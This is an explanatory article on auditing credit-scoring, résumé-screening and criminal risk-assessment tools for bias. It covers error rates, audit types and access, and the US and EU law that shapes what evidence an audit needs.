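# Auditing AI credit scoring, recruitment and sentencing tools for bias through adversarial testing

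## Credit, hiring and sentencing tools and how they are audited

Lenders, employers and courts use software that scores people from their records to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or release from jail. A bias audit checks whether such a tool works against people of a particular race, sex, age or other legally protected group. An adversarial audit sets out to find the tool's failures, and outsiders often run it without the owner's cooperation. The best-known case is the news organisation ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses this study as its example of an AI audit.

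Most of these tools are built and used in the same basic steps, and bias can enter at every one. A vendor, the company that makes the tool, collects past cases and picks an outcome to predict, such as default on a loan. A statistical model finds which features of those cases went with that outcome and gives each new person a score. The deployer, meaning the lender, employer or court that uses the tool, sets a threshold and decides what happens to people above and below it. A person may or may not then review the case.

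### Credit scores and underwriting models

American credit scores start from the files of credit bureaus, the companies that record how people repay their debts. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab drew up with a group of banks, lists the usual inputs: payment history, the share of available credit in use, the age of the accounts, their mix, and how many are new. A scoring model ranks applicants by how likely they are to default within a certain time. The two most common general scores, FICO and VantageScore, run from 300 to 850, and a higher number means lower risk. FICO (2026) says that 90 percent of top US lenders use its scores. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some lenders add alternative data, such as rent and utility payments.

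FinRegLab gives the example of a lender that approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600, and sends the people in between for further analysis. According to FICO, 48.1 percent of Americans with a score were at 750 or higher in April 2026, and 10.5 percent were below 550. If that lender's applicants resembled the whole scored population, the two cutoffs would decide at least 58 percent of cases. The score also affects the price of a loan. In another FinRegLab example, a borrower at 760 gets a mortgage at 6 percent and a borrower at 660 gets one at 6.7 percent.

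The training data are the first place to look for bias. They record how people handled the credit that lenders chose to give them, so a community that lenders avoided has thin credit files and low scores, and those files become training data for the next model. About a quarter of US adults have little or no credit history, according to FinRegLab, and low-income people, younger adults and households of color are overrepresented in that group.

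A model can also misjudge a group's risk even if it doesn't use race or sex as an input. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied about 80,000 personal loans from an online platform that approved and priced loans without human intervention. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained their own model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. The second error favored Black borrowers, which is a good reason for auditors not to assume the direction of a bias.

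### Résumé screeners, games and language models

Hiring tools are more varied. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, put the number of commercial products at over 250, from tools that write job adverts to systems that predict who will quit. It is uncertain how many employers use them to screen people. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 90 percent but qualifies it with "allegedly".

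In a typical résumé screener, a parser extracts jobs, dates and skills, a ranking model compares them with the job description, and a cutoff determines who goes forward. Different companies may supply the parts. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a parser may show no bias on its own and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking model and cutoff. The employer usually cannot inspect the vendor's model, and the vendor knows little about the employer's applicants.

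Other vendors use short games or questionnaires instead of résumés, and a model predicts candidates' job performance from the results. The weak point is often the training label, the past outcome the model learns to predict. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* gives the examples of performance reviews and salaries. If managers underrated women in past reviews, a model that predicts those reviews accurately will underrate women too.

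Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, don't need training on the employer's own records. A recruiter supplies the job description and the résumé and asks for a judgment. The form of the request matters a good deal. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran 210 résumés for 14 jobs through four models and asked for the judgment in six forms, including a yes or no, a numerical score, a choice between two candidates and a ranked list. Numerical scores generally tracked real differences in qualification better than yes-or-no answers did. When a model chose between two candidates, the order in which they appeared affected the choice. Two employers using the same model can therefore have quite different tools, and an audit of one employer's tool is weak evidence about the other's.

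A class action filed in January 2026 alleges that Eightfold AI scored job applicants from zero to five and discarded the low scorers before any person saw their applications. The vendor's customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The suit is about missing disclosures and makes no claim of bias, as National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) notes.

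### Risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole

Judges in some US states see a COMPAS risk score when sentencing, and prison staff in Catalonia use a risk tool called RisCanvi when advising on parole. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US courts use for bail, is the easiest of the three to follow because its makers publish how it works.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, mostly past charges, convictions and missed court dates. According to *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, the initiative that helps courts use the tool, the PSA predicts failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. Judges see the first two as scores from 1 to 6 and the third as a warning flag, according to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*. The tool makes no recommendations, so each locality draws up a table, the release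 conditions matrix, that matches scores to conditions of release. APPR stresses that the judge always makes the final decision.

The tool predicts arrests rather than crimes because courts have records of arrests, and nobody has a full record of crimes. Where police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, two people who behave identically but live in different neighborhoods will have different chances of a new arrest, and a model that predicts arrests well will reproduce that difference. Bias can also enter through the matrix, since a county can attach harsh conditions to a middling score, and through the judge, who may follow the score for some defendants and override it for others.

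### Counting the errors

Suppose a tool marks some of 100 defendants as high risk. The court releases all 100 before trial and waits to see who is rearrested.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | 20 (true positives) | 14 (false positives) | 34 |
| Not marked | 10 (false negatives) | 56 (true negatives) | 66 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of people with the predicted outcome, is 30 percent. The false positive rate, the share of people not rearrested who were marked high risk, is 14 of 70, or 20 percent. The false negative rate, the share of people rearrested who were not marked high risk, is 10 of 30, or 33 percent. People often confuse these rates with how far a high-risk mark can be trusted. Of the 34 people marked high risk, 20 were rearrested, or 59 percent.

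Suppose the court lowers its threshold, so that the tool marks five more of the people who were later rearrested and 14 more of those who were not. False negatives fall to 5 of 30, or 17 percent, while false positives double to 28 of 70, or 40 percent. The model is unchanged, so whoever sets the threshold is making a policy choice about which error to have more of.

An auditor draws up one such table for each group and compares them. "Positive" means that the tool predicts the outcome, whether or not that outcome is good for the person. If a hiring tool is designed to predict good performance, the error that hurts an applicant is therefore the false negative, in which a capable person is turned away. Real tables also lack some outcomes. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of someone it did not hire. APPR reports that the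 PSA's developers collected 1.5 million cases but could use about half, because in the rest the court had detained the person or the data were incomplete.

### The legal and statistical vocabulary

A protected group is defined by a trait that the law forbids basing decisions on, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of that trait, as when a lender takes ten points off every woman's score. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. For example, an employer that rejects anyone with a year's gap in their work history will probably turn away more women than men. If so, the rule has a disparate impact unless the job requires an unbroken work history.

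The usual first check for disparate impact is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass a screen, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The ratio alone does not show whether a tool is biased. Coots and colleagues warn that a low approval rate may reflect real differences in creditworthiness, so a gap in selection rates may come partly from a gap in base rates. But the records used to estimate base rates, such as arrest records, can also be biased.

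A proxy is a variable, such as a postcode or a surname, that carries information about a protected trait. Because of proxies, deleting the race column does not stop a model from using information about race. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a less obvious problem. A model can favor a group on one feature and mark it down on another, so the effects cancel and the selection rates look equal even though individuals still face different rules.

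### Kinds of audit

The word "audit" covers very different exercises.

| | Who runs it | Access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | A firm that the vendor or deployer hires | Documents and statistics that the client supplies | To show that the tool meets a stated requirement |
| Cooperative outside audit | Independent researchers or a specialist firm, by agreement with the owner | Code, data, models and staff, often under a confidentiality agreement | To find problems, fix them and perhaps publish |
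| Adversarial audit | Journalists, academics, campaign groups, regulators | Public records, test queries, data from affected people | To find failures and bring them to the public, a regulator or a court |
| Red-teaming | The vendor's staff, hired testers or outsiders | Anything from test queries to the full model | To find particular inputs or conditions that make the tool behave badly |

Two audits in the hiring industry show how much the terms of an audit agreement matter. HireVue, which sells interview software, hired the audit firm ORCAA. According to Brookings, ORCAA read the company's documents on a single assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse the data or test the models. Pymetrics, which sells game-based tests, let researchers from Northeastern University examine source code, data and seven models. The researchers stress-tested the code with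 synthetic data and kept the right to publish, but did not disclose bias statistics for the finished models. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), on audits of social media companies, also distinguishes between checking what a system is designed to do and observing what it does in practice.

An adversarial auditor often has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see inside the model. *AI Auditing and the Access Question* (Cen and Alur) argues that software suits this kind of test better than a human hiring panel does, because people can change their behavior when they know someone is watching. That holds only if the company gives the auditor the same system it uses on the public. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) offers some evidence that outsiders can learn a lot without seeing inside. In simulated audits of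 1,650 toy classifiers with five inputs each, more queries and more computing power improved estimates of the gap between two groups more than access to the internals did. However, access to the internals was decisive for catching a company that faked its answers.

Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* says that an audit from outside can start only once the tool is in use, and that it aims to identify instances of bias, not to give a complete verdict. (Eticas also uses "internal audit" for audits by outsiders who work with the developer, while Verma and colleagues use it for audits by a company's own staff, so the term needs checking wherever it appears.) Red-teaming focuses even more on finding individual failures. If a screener rejects one résumé because it mentions a women's chess club, that proves the failure exists, but measuring how often it happens requires a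 proper sample.

Audits for discrimination were done offline long before they were applied to software. In 1977 the US housing department sent matched pairs of Black and white testers to ask landlords and estate agents about the same homes. Economists adapted the method by sending employers fictitious résumés. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names. In the 2010s Christian Sandvig and colleagues adapted the idea to online platforms. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists the designs that grew out of their work, including scraping a site's results, running fake accounts known as sock puppets, and collecting data from volunteers.

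An auditor of a credit, hiring or sentencing tool normally begins with the law, because it determines which groups and which gaps count. The auditor then gets access to the tool, finds a way to learn people's race and sex, and chooses a fairness measure, ideally before seeing any results. The auditor tests the tool first on real decisions, then on matched pairs of applications, and then by deliberately searching for hidden failures. The auditor also checks the tool's explanations and how people use its scores. Before publishing the finding or taking it to the deployer, a regulator or a court, the auditor considers how the tool could have passed while still being biased.

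## Which law the audit has to answer to

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the legal claim. Suppose a lender's model marks down people who apply from cheap phones, and Black applicants are more likely to own one. Disparate treatment concerns whether race changed the decision, so the auditor might submit two applications that differ only in signs of race, or find emails showing that the designers picked the phone signal to keep Black applicants out. Disparate impact doesn't require proof of intent. The auditor measures the racial gap in approvals, works out how much of it comes from the phone signal, tests whether the signal predicts default, and looks for a model that predicts default equally well with a smaller gap.

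An audit designed for one claim can miss the other. Two applications with different names and the same phone would get the same answer from this model, so a test of matched pairs would find nothing. A model that takes points off every woman may still approve men and women at equal rates if the women who apply have better records, so a comparison of approval rates would miss the penalty.

Since 2025, US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, and the main consumer credit regulator now holds that this law never applied to credit. Most of the statutes are unchanged, so before designing any test, an auditor needs to know who could still bring a case based on the results.

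### Hiring: the three steps of a Title VII case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court first interpreted it to cover disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both shut out Black applicants at a higher rate. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

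The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote the disparate-impact claim into Title VII and set the order of proof. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel opinion otherwise hostile to the doctrine, describes three steps. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

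A résumé screener might pass 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, a gap of 16 percentage points. One of its rules deducts points for a year out of work. When the auditor switches the rule off and reruns the same résumés, 420 men and 340 women pass. The gap falls to 8 percentage points, so the rule accounts for half of it, which is evidence for the first step. At the second step, the employer might produce a study of whether people with a career gap did worse in the job. At the third, the auditor might show that a short skills test predicts performance as well as the rule does and leaves a gap of 9 percentage points.

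An applicant needs more than overall totals to get past the first step. In Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon company showed that its cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite people and its other jobs mostly to white people. The Supreme Court held that they also had to identify the hiring practice responsible. This is hard to do with machine learning, since a model may combine hundreds of features into one score. The 1991 Act has an exception that may help. An applicant who shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis may challenge the whole process as one practice. An employer could reply that the parts can be separated, because anyone with access to the software can rerun it with one input changed. An auditor who has that access should do the reruns.

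Title VII does not cover age or disability. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows disparate impact claims, but employers can defend themselves more easily by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that screen out a disabled person unless the criteria are job related, and one person's experience can be enough to support a claim. For example, a timed game that a candidate with a hand tremor cannot finish may be unlawful even if the problem would not show up in statistics.

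### Federal enforcement after Executive Order 14281

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, relied partly on the order when it stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue without the EEOC's support, though they must first file a charge with it.

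In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the EEOC's reading of Title VII unconstitutional. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability for such differences will start balancing their hiring by race. The Constitution, it says, bars the government from pushing them to do that. The office concludes that disparate impact can be used only to detect likely intentional discrimination.

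It would make all three steps harder for applicants. They would have to tie the gap to a specific practice in their first court filing. Courts would presume that tests and background checks are job related, and an employer would be liable only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". Applicants would also have to prove that their alternative works equally well, including on cost. In the example above, the employer could probably defend the career-gap rule without a study, and the skills test might fail as an alternative just because it costs money to run.

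The main obstacle to this argument is Griggs, which Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office answers that there was still a serious risk of intent, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Court did not give that as the reason for its ruling, though the office may be right about the company. Former EEOC leaders object, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, that the office relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in Ricci v. DeStefano, which no other justice joined. A better precedent for the office is Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a results-based section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court could do the same to Title VII.

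The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts. Another firm, Arnall Golden Gregory, advises employers that private disparate impact claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise. Anyone gathering evidence for such a suit would still be wise to prepare for the stricter version of each step.

The technical standards are also due to be partly rescinded. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a selection procedure with a disparate impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. They also contain the four-fifths rule. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC planned to take final action in November 2026 to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*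 reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the statute's three steps in place but remove the federal benchmark that employers and auditors have used to decide what counts as validation.

### Credit: the end of the effects test in Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, sex, age and several other traits, including receipt of public assistance. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. From 1977 it included a statement that Congress had intended judgments of creditworthiness to be subject to an "effects test" taken from Griggs and another employment case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, removed the test in a rule that was published on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21, 2026.

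The new text rejects the effects test, but a lender can still violate the Act by using a neutral criterion as a proxy if someone "designed or applied" it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected trait. An auditor who shows that postcode predicts race therefore also needs evidence of intent, such as design notes, staff messages, or a record of which features the lender considered and why it kept postcode. A lender that kept using a proxy after learning of its effect might still avoid liability, since courts in constitutional cases distinguish between acting because of an effect and acting in spite of it.

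The CFPB justified the change almost entirely by the wording of the statute. It concluded that "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action, as KPMG (2026) reports, and that it therefore did not need to consider the Act's purpose. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first suit against the rule, points out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in Griggs itself. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments cited Griggs with approval, and in 1995 and 1997 Congress declined to pass bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Eight federal bodies, including the Justice Department, accepted disparate impact claims under the Act in a 1994 policy statement.

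The opponents' argument from wording is the weaker part of their case. In Griggs the phrase appears in the Court's description of unlawful barriers, but the section of Title VII at issue also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. ECOA has no such clause. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on consumer finance law, notes that the Act lacks the usual language for disparate impact and says the Supreme Court may well rule against disparate impact claims under it. The Senate report is harder for the CFPB to answer because it shows what Congress had in mind when it extended the Act to race, though a court that looks only at the text may give the report little weight.

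The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of which it said opposed the rule, according to Husch Blackwell. Attorneys general from 21 jurisdictions had urged it not to proceed, according to Orrick's *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB’s amendments to Regulation B* (2025). The agency expects lenders to save on compliance but said it had no data to measure the savings. It also acknowledged that some consumers may have weaker legal protections or more difficulty getting credit, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

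Two suits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. They say the agency misread the statute, allowed only 32 days for comment and failed to analyze the costs properly. They also dispute Russell Vought's authority to act as its director. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, test lenders' models for discrimination, and they say lenders have already cut back on this work. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule applies while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

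The rule also affects audits of loan advertising. Regulation B used to forbid "acts or practices" that would discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, explains that the ban now covers only statements and images, and only if the lender knows or should know that they suggest worse treatment. An auditor who finds that an algorithm shows prime loan offers mainly in white neighborhoods will have trouble using that provision.

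In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also polices lenders, stopped enforcing disparate impact too. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) describes the move as bringing the FTC into line with other federal agencies. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the agency says it will no longer bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA or under its general power against unfair business practices, though it promises to keep pursuing intentional discrimination in lending. It also attacks the usual methods of measurement, calling a common technique for estimating race from surname and address "dodgy" and listing the four-fifths rule among other "suspect methodologies". The statement is not binding, even on the FTC, but lenders' lawyers can now quote it against an audit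 that uses either method.

### What survives in credit

Home loans remain the clearest case for a disparate impact claim. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and loans for repairs, and in Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015) the Supreme Court held that the Act allows such claims. The Court also required plaintiffs to trace the disparity to a particular policy. In January 2026 the US housing department proposed to repeal its own disparate impact regulation. According to NCLC, repeal would not remove the claim, which rests on the statute.

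State law is usually the best basis for challenging discrimination in credit cards, car loans and personal loans. NCLC counts credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi and singles out those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that state law may still forbid credit decisions with a disparate impact. The same model can therefore be open to challenge in New York but much harder to challenge in a state whose courts require proof of intent, so an auditor should record where each applicant lives.

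A borrower can still sue under ECOA and ask the court to reject the CFPB's reading. Since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's view of an ambiguous statute. But ECOA protects lenders who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, and a lender would surely invoke that protection for decisions it made after July 21, 2026.

### Sentencing: why gaps alone rarely win

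The Constitution provides the main protections for a defendant whose risk score is too high, since neither Title VII nor ECOA covers sentencing. Equal protection limits the government's power to treat people differently by race or sex, and due process requires a fair procedure. State sentencing laws may add to these protections.

Equal protection claims require proof of discriminatory purpose. In Washington v. Davis (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, DC, failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that the difference did not by itself make the test unconstitutional. Three years later, in Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney, it upheld a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. The state knew that the preference would hurt women, but the Court required proof that the state had adopted it at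 least partly because of that harm.

In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), the Supreme Court applied the same requirement to criminal punishment. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for 39 nonracial variables, the researchers found that defendants charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black victims. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him, five to four, because he had not shown that the people who decided his case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

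A study of risk scores would meet the same objection. If a tool wrongly flags Black defendants twice as often as white defendants, the finding is important for policy, but a court following McCleskey would ask whether anyone intended the difference. An auditor has a much stronger case if race is an input, because courts subject racial classifications to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law. Explicit use of sex also needs a strong justification, though a lesser one. If the tool uses neither, the auditor needs evidence about why officials chose the tool, its features or its thresholds. Statistics can help show purpose but will rarely be enough on their own.

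Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers bodies that take federal money, including many courts and prison agencies, but it offers little extra help. The Justice Department's Title VI regulations used to prohibit unintended disparate impact. In December 2025 the department moved to rescind those rules on the ground that Title VI reaches only intentional discrimination, as the Office of Legal Counsel explains.

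### State v. Loomis and the secret formula

Due process gives defendants a different argument, because they have a right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far that right extends to software in State v. Loomis, decided in July 2016. Prosecutors in La Crosse had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

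Loomis raised three objections. Northpointe, the vendor, treated the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his score was accurate. The score was based on how groups of similar people had behaved, which he said denied him an individual sentence. And the tool took his sex into account. He asked for a new sentencing hearing without the tool.

The court rejected all three. It reasoned that secrecy had not denied Loomis a chance to challenge the score, because the score came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, and he had seen the report and could point out mistakes in either source. It accepted the use of group data because the judge had also considered other information about him. It accepted the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would be less accurate. Loomis had not made an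 equal protection claim, so the court did not decide one. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

The reasoning on secrecy is the weakest part of the decision. A defendant who checks the inputs can learn whether the tool has the right number of past arrests, but not how many points each arrest adds or whether those points reflect real differences in risk. A formula can produce a badly wrong score from accurate facts. Because COMPAS's formula was a trade secret, the two sides disagreed about how it used sex. The state said that the tool only compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis said that it counted being male as a risk factor.

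The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in a sentence. They must also explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings that:

- the vendor's claim of secrecy prevents disclosure of how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores
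- the scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person
- nobody had yet completed a study to validate the tool on Wisconsin's own population
- some studies suggest that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
- its makers designed it for decisions by the prison service after sentencing.

A warning may be of little help to a judge who has no way of knowing how wrong the score might be. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining its product. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so Loomis binds only Wisconsin's courts, although lawyers elsewhere cite it.

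For an auditor, the warnings are more useful than the holding. An outside study can address two of them by establishing whether the scores are accurate for local defendants and whether the errors affect one group more than others. A defense lawyer could use such a study at a sentencing hearing to argue that the judge should give the score little weight, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. Legislatures can also address secrecy directly, as Idaho did in 2019 when it opened the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and barred the tools' makers from using trade secrecy to block a party's request for them in court.

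### State AI rules

California has gone furthest on hiring tools. Regulations under its employment discrimination law, in force since October 1, 2025, confirm that an employer can be liable for disparate impact from an automated system. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. In a lawsuit, relevant evidence includes the quality, scope and date of any bias testing, and the employer's response to the results. An employer that ignores an audit's finding of bias may therefore be worse off than one that makes changes in response.

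A second set of California rules, under the state's privacy law, covers automated decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters. Businesses that already use such tools have until January 1, 2027, to give people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. The rules apply when software fully or substantially replaces human judgment. They don't apply to courts, and they exempt much of the data that lenders hold because a federal financial privacy law covers it.

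Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on the subject. As enacted, it requires vendors and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact, in fields such as employment and lending. Deployers must also do yearly impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. It was originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 legislators delayed it to June 30, 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite it.

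Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025. From July 1, 2026, the amendments widen the right to opt out of profiling used in important automated decisions, such as those on loans, and require companies that do this profiling to assess the risks. The privacy law does not protect people as job applicants or employees, so the amendments matter more for credit than for recruitment. Both states have returned to the subject repeatedly, so an auditor should check the current text and dates before building a test around either law.

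### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes tools in all three fields as high-risk. These include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and software that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect fraud. They also include tools that law enforcement bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending, and tools that help judges research and apply the law. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, is probably high-risk too, because the Act counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has also banned tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

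The vendor of a high-risk tool must examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. It must also test accuracy, document the system, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. In these fields the vendor generally checks its own compliance, without an outside body. Deployers must follow the vendor's instructions, keep the tool's logs and assign trained people to oversee it. Public bodies and deployers of credit-scoring tools must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A US vendor is covered if people in the EU are subject to its tool's output.

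These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here. An auditor needs to confirm which date applies to the tool before accusing a company of breaching one of these duties.

The AI Act mostly regulates process, so a vendor can break it without discriminating against anyone. Discrimination claims come from older EU equality laws, which forbid "indirect discrimination", the European counterpart of disparate impact. The claimant shows that a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and the defendant must then show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. At EU level, these laws cover race and sex in employment and credit, but age and disability only in employment.

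### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Field | Claim | Evidence the audit must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Disparate treatment under Title VII | Decisions that change when only the signs of race or sex change, or records showing intent |
| Hiring | Disparate impact under Title VII, now mainly in private suits | A gap in selection rates traced to a particular practice; evidence on whether the practice is job related; an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap |
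| Credit | Disparate treatment under ECOA | Decisions that change with identity, or a proxy together with evidence that the lender chose or used it on purpose |
| Credit | Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act (home loans) or state law | A gap traced to a policy; evidence on its business justification; a less discriminatory alternative |
| Sentencing | Equal protection | Race or sex as an input, or proof of a discriminatory purpose, with statistics as support |
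| Sentencing | Due process | Errors in the defendant's data; poor accuracy on local defendants; signs that the score decided the sentence |
| All three, in the EU | Breach of the AI Act | Missing or inadequate bias checks, accuracy tests, documentation, logs or human oversight |
| Hiring and credit, in the EU | Indirect discrimination | A particular disadvantage for a protected group; evidence on whether the practice is appropriate and necessary |

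## Getting access to the tool and to data on race and sex

Vendors and deployers hold most of the evidence that these legal claims require. Eticas Foundation advises auditors to ask before starting whether they can observe the tool's inputs or outputs, find public records about it, or reach the people it affects. Any one of these is enough to continue. When Eticas could not get the police data behind VioGén, a Spanish tool that rates the risk of further domestic violence, it used a public record of homicide victims. Such a record can show that the tool rated some victims' risk too low, but not how often its low ratings are correct.

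### Four levels of access

| Access | How an outsider gets it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records and interviews | Official reports, open data, conversations with staff and affected people | How people use the tool; its overall accuracy, if someone has published it | Which rule produced a score |
| Decision logs | Public records requests, court orders, agreements with the deployer | Gaps between groups in selection rates and, where outcomes are known, in errors | What the tool would have done with a different application |
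| Black-box queries | A public website, a trial account, a paid subscription | Whether changing one input changes the result | How often such inputs occur in real life, or what staff do with the score |
| Model and training data | The owner's consent, a regulator, a court | The weights, the cutoffs and flaws in the data | How people act on the score |

The levels run from least to most knowledge of the mechanism, but a higher level doesn't replace a lower one. Someone with the complete source code of a bail tool still has to talk to people at the courthouse to learn when judges ignore it.

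Published statistics can also let outside researchers study a tool without seeing it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official report from 2014 gave RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, a sensitivity of 77 percent and a specificity of 57 percent. This means the tool had rated 77 percent of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57 percent of those who did not as low risk. Researchers such as Martínez Garay (2016) could work from these results.

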